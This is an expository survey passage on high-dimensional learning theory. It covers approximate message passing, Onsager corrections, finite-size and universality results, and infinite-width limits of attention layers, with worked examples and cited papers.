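Since the gap between training and test error comes from Onsager terms, one can change the training rule so that it subtracts them. Lovig (2026), in *Decoupled Descent*, does this for classification. Let $\psi$ be the loss on one example as a function of its prediction, and let the learning rate $\eta$ absorb the factor $1/\delta$. For a model with a single weight vector, the simplest version of the rule is

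$$h^t=X\theta^t+\eta\sum_{s<t}\psi'(h^s),\qquad \theta^{t+1}=\theta^t-\eta\Big(X^\top\psi'(h^t)-\delta\,c_t\,\theta^t\Big),$$

where $c_t$ is the average of $\psi''(h^t)$ over the examples. The sum in the first formula undoes the pull that each example has exerted on its own prediction. In the regression example after one step, it would add $\eta r^0/\delta$ back to $r^1$ and leave $b^1-w$, whose mean square is 1.5, the test error.

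By the theorem, the training error computed from $h^t$ and the test error of $\theta^t$ become equal as $n$ and $d$ grow, at every step of a run of fixed length. One can therefore use this training error to choose the stopping time, learning rate or model size, without setting examples aside for validation.

The theorem assumes that the examples come from a fixed number of Gaussian clusters, and that the label depends only on the cluster. The model may have a fixed number of hidden neurons, and every step uses the full data set.

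The identity makes the training error an accurate estimate of the test error, but it does not make either error small. By the Gaussian identity, the term $\delta c_t\theta^t$ is also part of the gradient of the test loss, where it usually shrinks the weights. Subtracting it therefore removes some useful descent along with an effect of reusing the data. To allow the shrinkage to be restored, the general form of the rule multiplies $\theta^t$ by a damping factor. The sum in $h^t$ then counts older steps geometrically less.

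Lovig tested Decoupled Descent on three problems. The first was an artificial task that satisfies the assumptions. Its label is the exclusive-or of two hidden signs, so no single linear rule can separate the classes. Decoupled Descent reached a lower test error than gradient descent on this task. The second task was to tell handwritten zeros from eights in images with added noise, and the training error tracked the test error at several layer widths. In the third, a small network was trained to distinguish cats from dogs using features from ResNet-18, an existing image network. The training and test errors no longer agreed exactly, but the gap was smaller than with gradient descent.

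### When the test loss is the wrong target

Decoupled Descent assumes that the goal is a low test loss. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be false in learning without labels. Each example contains two hidden directions $u$ and $v$, with random strengths $\lambda$ and $\nu$, in Gaussian noise. The strengths depend on each other but are uncorrelated, for example $\nu=(\lambda^2-1)/\sqrt2$ with $\lambda$ standard Gaussian. The model also rescales the data along $v$ so that their variance there is the same as in a direction of pure noise. PCA uses only variances and correlations, so it can find $u$ but never $v$.

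AMP finds both directions once $n/d$ exceeds $1/\mathbb E[\lambda^2]^2$, which is one example per dimension if $\lambda$ has variance 1. PCA needs the same ratio to find $u$ alone. Conde Mendes and colleagues use AMP as a benchmark for what any efficient algorithm can achieve. A simulated run agreed well with the predicted accuracy of the best possible estimator.

They then study an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with one hidden neuron and one weight vector for both encoding and decoding. Its expected loss depends on the weights only through the average of $\sigma(z)^2-2z\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the input to the neuron. The shape of this function determines which dependence the autoencoder can detect. For $\tanh$ the function is even, so the autoencoder misses the third-order moment $\mathbb E[\lambda^2\nu]$ of the example above but detects $\mathbb E[\lambda^3\nu]$.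 For ReLU the even part of the function is quadratic, so the autoencoder misses $\mathbb E[\lambda^3\nu]$. It can detect $\mathbb E[\lambda^2\nu]$, though not for every distribution of the strengths.

A linear autoencoder is equivalent to PCA and has the lowest reconstruction error on new data. The nonlinear one reconstructs worse but finds $v$. Choosing between them by test loss would favour the linear one, which misses the hidden structure, so Conde Mendes and colleagues suggest judging them by a later task, such as predicting the sign of an example's component along $v$ from a few labels.

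### Are Gaussian data a fair model?

In Tensor Programs the Gaussian assumption is harmless, because it concerns the initial weights, which practitioners do draw from a random number generator. The theorems above require the entries of the data to be independent or nearly so, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated.

Part of the reply is that the theorem of Celentano and colleagues holds for independent entries of any distribution with mean 0, the right variance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Data made of random signs, for example, give the same limit. But the theorem still requires the entries to be independent, which is the assumption that images violate most.

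In the cluster and autoencoder models, the noise is Gaussian but the signal is not, and the autoencoder example depends on moments that purely Gaussian data do not have. Such models can explain how a network finds a few important directions in a noisy background. They explain little about data whose structure fills many directions at once, because the number of clusters or hidden directions must stay fixed as $d$ grows.

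The image experiments with Decoupled Descent test the assumption directly. Lovig also whitened the ResNet features, using a linear transformation to make them uncorrelated with equal variance and so closer to what the theory assumes. The exact identity still did not hold. On real features, the corrections therefore remove some of the bias from reusing data, but the training error cannot yet replace a validation set.

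## Finite size, non-Gaussian matrices and attention layers

The theorems behind state evolution and Tensor Programs assume that the matrix has Gaussian entries and that its size goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed. In practice, matrices are finite, many measurement matrices are not Gaussian, and algorithms sometimes run for many steps. The theorems also leave out some network operations, most importantly attention with its usual scaling.

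### How many steps a finite matrix allows

Rush and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, proved a version of state evolution for matrices of finite size. They take a Gaussian matrix, and a signal and noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. For a test function $\phi$ such as the squared error, the average over the coordinates after $t+1$ steps satisfies

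$$P\Big(\big|\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i\phi(x_i^{t+1},x_{0,i})-\mathbb E\,\phi(\eta_t(X+\tau_tZ),X)\big|\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le K_t\,e^{-\kappa_tn\varepsilon^2},$$

$$K_t=C^{2t}(t!)^{10},\qquad\kappa_t=\frac1{c^{2t}(t!)^{22}} .$$

For a fixed number of steps, the probability of a visible deviation from state evolution falls exponentially in $n$. But the bound is useful only if $n$ is much larger than $(t!)^{22}$, which is about $10^{46}$ at $t=5$. This is far too pessimistic, since actual runs agree well with state evolution when $n$ is only several hundred. The bound does allow $t$ to grow with $n$, but only more slowly than $\log n/\log\log n$. Rush and Venkataramanan believed that any proof by induction would produce such factorials. They left open whether the limit on $t$ comes from AMP itself or only from the proof.

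This limit is slightly too low, because an algorithm that shrinks its error by a constant factor at each step needs a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ to reach an error of $n^{-\varepsilon}$. *A Non-Asymptotic Framework for Approximate Message Passing in Spiked Models* (2022) pointed out this gap and closed it for finding a low-rank signal in a noisy matrix, where its analysis allows a number of steps almost proportional to $n$.

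Li and Wei (2024), in *A non-asymptotic distributional theory of approximate message passing*, did the same for sparse regression and for regression with outliers. They show that after $t$ steps the error in the input to the threshold function is a weighted sum of $t$ independent Gaussian vectors plus a residual. In units where the noise vector has length of order 1, the residual has length at most of order $(t\log^2n/n)^{1/3}$, for $t$ up to order $n/\log^4n$. This bound has no factorials, so the earlier restriction on the number of steps came from the proofs. The logarithms still matter at practical sizes. With the unspecified constants set to 1, the result covers about 27 steps at $n=1{,}000{,}000$, and the bound on the residual after 27 steps is 0.17.

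In some problems, the limit theorem does not just become inaccurate after many steps but misses the main event. Chen, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*, study the recovery of a vector $\theta^*$ with $d$ coordinates from $n=\delta d$ squared measurements $(x_i\cdot\theta^*)^2$. AMP starts from a random vector, whose correlation $\rho_0$ with $\theta^*$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$. As $d\to\infty$ this becomes zero, and state evolution started at zero stays there forever. In a finite system, the correlation instead follows

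$$\rho_{t+1}\approx\sqrt{2\delta}\;\rho_t+\text{noise of variance }5/d .$$

If $\delta>1/2$, the factor exceeds 1, so each step amplifies the small accidental correlation. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.8$, the factor is 1.26, and $\rho$ takes about 20 steps to grow from 0.01 to order 1. A system a hundred times larger takes about 10 more steps. The number of steps grows like $\log d$, so no theorem for a fixed number of steps can describe this growth.

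After the correlation reaches order 1, state evolution applies again. Chen and colleagues prove that, for $\delta$ between 0.5 and about 1.13, state evolution remains accurate for about $n^{1/3}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Above 1.13, AMP reaches any fixed accuracy in order $\log n$ steps. The earlier *Approximate message passing from random initialization with applications to $\mathbb{Z}_{2}$ synchronization* (2023) shows that AMP starts from noise in a similar way in a different problem, the recovery of unknown signs from noisy products of pairs.

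### Finite width and growing depth

For neural networks, the corresponding question is how far a network of width $n$ is from its infinite-width limit. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, measure this with the Wasserstein distance. One pairs random draws from the two distributions so that the pairs lie as close together as possible, and the distance is their typical separation. Write $h^{(\ell)}$ for the vectors in the program, $\bar h^{(\ell)}$ for their Gaussian limits and $n_\ell$ for their lengths. If all functions are Lipschitz, then

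$$\mathcal W_p\left(\Big(\frac{h^{(\ell)}}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\Big)_\ell,\Big(\frac{\bar h^{(\ell)}}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\Big)_\ell\right)\le c\sum_{m}\frac1{\sqrt m},$$

where the sum runs over the hidden widths. Making every layer four times wider halves the bound.

The proof goes through the program line by line. Given the earlier lines, a matrix product is Gaussian both in the real network and in the limit, with slightly different means and variances. Agazzi and colleagues use the same Gaussian noise for both, so the two products differ only because of their means and variances. These differences come from inner products of earlier vectors, which deviate from their limits by order $1/\sqrt m$. Applying a Lipschitz function then multiplies the error by at most a constant.

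The programs may use a matrix many times, as a recurrent network does, but they never use its transpose. The theorem therefore covers the forward pass but not gradients or training. The earlier test of an LSTM with 1,000 neurons compared gradients, so this bound does not explain the accuracy seen in that test.

For fully connected networks, Trevisan had already proved a faster rate, one over the smallest width. Agazzi and colleagues also simulated 5,000 random networks at each width and fitted a power of the width to the distance from the limit. The exponents were $-0.58$ for a recurrent network, $-0.72$ and $-0.92$ for a shallow and a deep fully connected network, and $-0.80$ for a residual network, which adds each layer's output to its input. Using 5,000 samples adds an error of about 0.014 at every width, which flattens the curves, so the fits confirm convergence but do not determine the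 rate.

The constant $c$ belongs to one fixed program. If the network becomes deeper as it becomes wider, the program changes too, and the limit can be different. A linear network shows this. Multiplying a vector by an $n\times n$ Gaussian matrix with entries of variance $1/n$ multiplies its squared length by the average of $n$ squared standard Gaussians, a random factor with mean 1 and variance $2/n$. After $L$ layers with independent matrices, the squared length $q$ (starting from 1) satisfies

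$$\mathbb E[q]=1,\qquad\mathbb E[q^2]=\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^L\approx e^{2L/n}.$$

For fixed depth $L$, $\mathbb E[q^2]$ tends to 1 as the width $n$ grows, so $q$ becomes a constant. If $L$ grows in proportion to $n$, $q$ stays random. Its logarithm is a sum of many small independent terms, so it tends to a Gaussian with mean $-L/n$ and variance $2L/n$. Given $q$, the network's output is Gaussian with variance proportional to $q$, so overall the output is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. At $L=n$ the mean of $q$ is 1 but its median is only $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, because a few networks with very large outputs raise the mean. For ReLU with weights of variance $2/n$, each layer multiplies $q$ by a factor with variance $5/n$ instead of $2/n$, so the fluctuations of $q$ become large at smaller depths.

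Skip connections can remove this effect. If each layer computes $h+L^{-1/2}Wh$, the squared length of $h$ grows on average by a factor $1+1/L$ per layer, with a relative fluctuation of variance about $4/(Ln)$. Over $L$ layers these variances add up to about $4/n$, which vanishes as $n$ grows, however deep the network is. The order in which width and depth go to infinity then doesn't matter. Agazzi and colleagues credit Hayou with formalising this exchange of limits. They also cite Peluchetti and Favaro, who showed that when only the depth of a residual network goes to infinity, the layers act like many small random steps and the network converges to a diffusion, a continuous random path.

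### Matrices that are not Gaussian

The Onsager term comes from sums of squared entries, which tend to 1 for many distributions besides the Gaussian. Sums of higher powers vanish as $n$ grows. For example, if the entries are of size $1/\sqrt n$, then $\sum_j|A_{ij}|^3$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. We therefore expect state evolution to depend only on the mean and variance of the entries, a property called universality. *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (2012) proved this for entries with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

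*Universality of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms and Tensor Networks* (Wang, Zhong and Fan, 2022) allows much less regular matrices. For a symmetric matrix $W$ with independent entries of mean 0, it requires that $n\,\mathbb E|W_{ij}|^p$ tends to 0 uniformly for every $p\ge3$. The variances may differ between entries as long as those in each row sum to about 1 and their pattern is unrelated to the starting vector. The proof approximates the functions by polynomials, which turns every average of interest into a sum of products of matrix entries. A counting argument then shows that these sums have the same limits as for Gaussian matrices.

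Sparse random graphs can violate the condition. Suppose each pair of $n$ nodes is connected with probability $k/n$, so that a node has about $k$ neighbours, and the adjacency matrix is shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance $1/n$. A fraction $k/n$ of the entries is then about $1/\sqrt k$, and the rest are nearly zero. This gives $n\,\mathbb E|W_{ij}|^p\approx k^{1-p/2}$, which vanishes only if $k$ grows with $n$. The theorem covers graphs with $k$ of order $\log n$. If $k$ stays fixed, single entries remain important in every sum.

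Gaussian conditioning itself does not extend to other matrices. Take two independent entries $a$ and $b$ and suppose that we know $a+b$. If they are Gaussian with equal variance, then $a-b$ is independent of the sum. If they are random signs and $a+b=2$, then both are 1, so $a-b=0$. Dwivedi and Kim (2026), in *Universality of approximate message passing under a fourth-moment tail condition*, prove a general version of this. Suppose that a matrix has independent entries of mean 0 and variance $1/n$, and that we know its products with one vector on each side. The part of the matrix that these products fix is independent of the rest, for every choice of the two vectors, only if the entries are Gaussian. An earlier argument by Nguyen and Kim used this independence for non-Gaussian matrices, so it does not prove its conclusion.

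Dwivedi and Kim use Lindeberg's method, replacing the entries with Gaussian ones one at a time and bounding the total change. Because the new entries have the same mean and variance as the old, each replacement has an effect proportional to the third power of the entry, or $n^{-3/2}$. Averaging over the coordinates reduces this effect by a further factor of about $n$. With about $n^2$ entries, the total change is roughly $n^2\cdot n^{-3/2}\cdot n^{-1}=n^{-1/2}$. For independent draws from one fixed distribution, their theorem requires only a finite fourth moment, which keeps the matrix from stretching any vector too far. The functions must be Lipschitz with a continuous derivative, and the averages converge in probability, which is slightly weaker than almost sure convergence.

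They also show that it is not enough for the variances to be right on average. If half of the rows have entries of variance $0.5/n$ and the other half $1.5/n$, the average variance is $1/n$. But the coordinates of $Ax$ then have two different variances, so their overall distribution is not Gaussian.

Tensor programs have a similar universality, except in a network's first layer. The hidden matrices have $n$ entries in each row, so for reasonable distributions only the variance of the weights matters. The first layer sums over a fixed number of inputs, so if its weights are random signs, its neurons never become Gaussian. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, cite work that finds the usual Gaussian process limit for networks with non-Gaussian weights. Agazzi and colleagues cite a 2026 proof for deep networks that uses Lindeberg's method.

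### Matrices with other eigenvalues

Universality does not extend to matrices with strongly dependent entries. For example, the usual Onsager term is wrong for rotationally invariant matrices, an important class of the form $W=ODO^\top$, where $O$ is a uniformly random rotation and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with any eigenvalues.

To see why, let the eigenvalues have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment $\mu_3$. Start from an independent standard Gaussian vector $z$ and run AMP with the identity as its function:

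$$z_1=Wz,\qquad z_2=Wz_1-z,\qquad z_3=Wz_2-z_1=W^3z-2Wz .$$

The component of $z_3$ along $z$ is the average eigenvalue of $W^3-2W$, which is $\mu_3$. For a Gaussian matrix $\mu_3$ is zero, so $z_3$ is noise with no component along $z$. If instead a fifth of the eigenvalues are 2 and the rest are $-\tfrac12$, the mean is still 0 and the variance 1, but $\mu_3=1.5$, so $z_3$ contains the starting vector with coefficient 1.5. This coefficient comes from the products $W_{ij}W_{jk}W_{ki}$ around triangles of indices, which have random signs and cancel when the entries are independent, but have a nonzero sum here.

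The correct algorithm therefore subtracts a multiple of every earlier vector, with coefficients that depend on the whole eigenvalue distribution. Wang and colleagues describe this general rule, which reduces to the usual one when the eigenvalues follow the semicircle law. They prove that its state evolution also holds for some matrices with much less randomness, such as those built from randomly chosen rows of a Fourier transform. These matrices are useful in practice because computers can multiply by them quickly.

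In *Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) simulated phase retrieval with measurement matrices taken from two genomics datasets. The version of AMP that is optimal for Gaussian matrices lost its advantage. Their own version, which adapts to the singular values, performed best, and the theory for rotationally invariant matrices predicted its accuracy well.

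### Functions with jumps

Yang's Master Theorem covers functions with jumps, but an AMP user still has to know which Onsager coefficient to use. The usual coefficient is the average derivative of the function. For a receiver that rounds every estimate to the nearest allowed value, this derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the usual Onsager term is zero.

Ranasinghe, Takahashi and de Abreu (2026), in *On the State Evolution of Approximate Message Passing with Discontinuous Denoisers*, give the correct coefficient. If the function $\eta$ jumps by $\Delta_j$ at the points $\beta_j$, it is

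$$\bar b=\mathbb E\big[\eta'(X+\tau Z)\big]+\sum_j\Delta_j\,f_\tau(\beta_j),$$

where $f_\tau$ is the probability density of the input $X+\tau Z$, and $\eta'$ is taken away from the jumps. The second term is the effect of the inputs that lie close enough to a jump for a small push to carry them across. For the sign function of a standard Gaussian, the jump is 2 and the density at zero is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the coefficient is 0.80, which agrees with the value that the tensor program rules gave for $A^\top\mathrm{sign}(Av)$.

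They prove that AMP with this coefficient follows state evolution for a fixed number of steps, if the measurements contain some noise. Their proof replaces each jump with a steep ramp, so that the theorem of Bayati and Montanari applies, and bounds the number of coordinates that the two versions treat differently.

This result and Yang's overlap, but neither contains the other. Yang only requires the functions to grow no faster than a polynomial, but the signal must be a function of this kind applied to Gaussian numbers. Ranasinghe and colleagues allow any signal with finite variance, including heavy-tailed ones. They also cover a coefficient that the receiver estimates during the run from its own residual and the known distribution of the signal. In a tensor program, such a coefficient requires the extended language and its additional rank stability condition, which they did not check.

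In simulations with eight signal levels and 8,192 unknowns, the mean squared error after 12 steps was within $4.3\times10^{-5}$ of its predicted value of 0.025. Without the jump term, the error ended about 1.5 above the prediction, which is worse than guessing zero for every symbol. Finite size still mattered when the coefficient was computed in advance. At a higher signal-to-noise ratio, 7 of 400 runs with 1,024 unknowns left the predicted path and did not recover, compared with none of 200 runs with 4,096 unknowns.

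### Attention scores that stay random

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention to let each word of a text draw on the others. For word $i$, the layer computes a score for every word $j$ from their vectors $x^i$ and $x^j$:

$$p_{ij}=\frac1{\sqrt n}\,(W^Qx^i)\cdot(W^Kx^j).$$

The softmax function turns the scores of word $i$ into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to 1 and are larger for higher scores. The output for word $i$ is the average of the vectors $W^OW^Vx^j$, weighted by $a_{ij}$. All four matrices are random and independent at initialisation. A layer usually has several such heads and adds their outputs.

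The score is a sum of $n$ products of independent numbers with mean 0, divided by $\sqrt n$. The sum is of order $\sqrt n$, so the score stays random as $n$ grows, and its distribution tends to a Gaussian. In the programs considered so far, a quantity shared by all neurons was an average over many coordinates and became a constant, but here one random number affects all $n$ coordinates of the output.

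Suppose there are two words whose vectors are uncorrelated and have average square 1. The two scores of a word are then independent standard Gaussians. If the scores are equal, both weights are $\tfrac12$ and each output coordinate has variance $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. If one score is much larger, the variance is close to 1. Over random networks, the variance has mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.13. Each coordinate is thus Gaussian given the scores, but overall it is a mixture of Gaussians. The mixture is hard to notice in a single coordinate, where the fourth moment is only 4% above that of a Gaussian with the same variance. It is easier to see in the whole vector, whose average square remains random at any width and passes this randomness to the next layer.

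Yang's early treatment avoided the problem by dividing the scores by $n$. The scores then tend to zero, so an untrained layer gives every word equal weight, whatever the words are, and its output is a Gaussian process in the limit. The maximal update parametrization uses the same division, so it has the same limit at initialisation.

In 2020 Hron and colleagues kept the usual scaling and let the number of heads grow with the dimension. According to Sakai and colleagues, Hron's group showed numerically that a single head gives non-Gaussian outputs even at infinite dimension, and proved that infinitely many heads give a Gaussian process. The heads have independent scores, so their random variances average out. In the example with two words, 64 heads (with the sum divided by $\sqrt{64}$) reduce the standard deviation of the variance from 0.13 to 0.016. The Gaussian approximation is therefore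 quite good in this example when there are many heads, though not exact.

Sakai and colleagues extended the Master Theorem to a finite number of heads. Averages over coordinates no longer converge to constants but to random numbers that depend on the limiting scores:

$$\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^n\psi(h_\alpha^1,\dots,h_\alpha^k)\;\overset{d}{\longrightarrow}\;\mathbb E\big[\psi(Z^{h^1},\dots,Z^{h^k})\,\big|\,\mathring p_1,\dots,\mathring p_r\big].$$

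The limiting scores $\mathring p_1,\dots,\mathring p_r$ are jointly Gaussian and independent of the variables that represent the vectors entering the attention layer. This independence, which makes the limit easy to compute, holds because each coordinate contributes only a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ to a score, so knowing a few coordinates gives almost no information about the score.

With two heads and four words, the difference between 50,000 simulated outputs at each width and the limit shrank steadily as the width grew from 16 to 1,024. The prediction also held with 256 heads at width 256, and with only 64 dimensions per head, as in practical models.

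The theorem covers one attention layer at initialisation, with new matrices for the scores and no transposes, so it does not apply to a stack of such layers or to gradients. The error bound of Agazzi and colleagues extends to attention, but only when one divides the scores by $n$. They note that the usual scaling would require a central limit theorem with an explicit rate in place of their law of large numbers.
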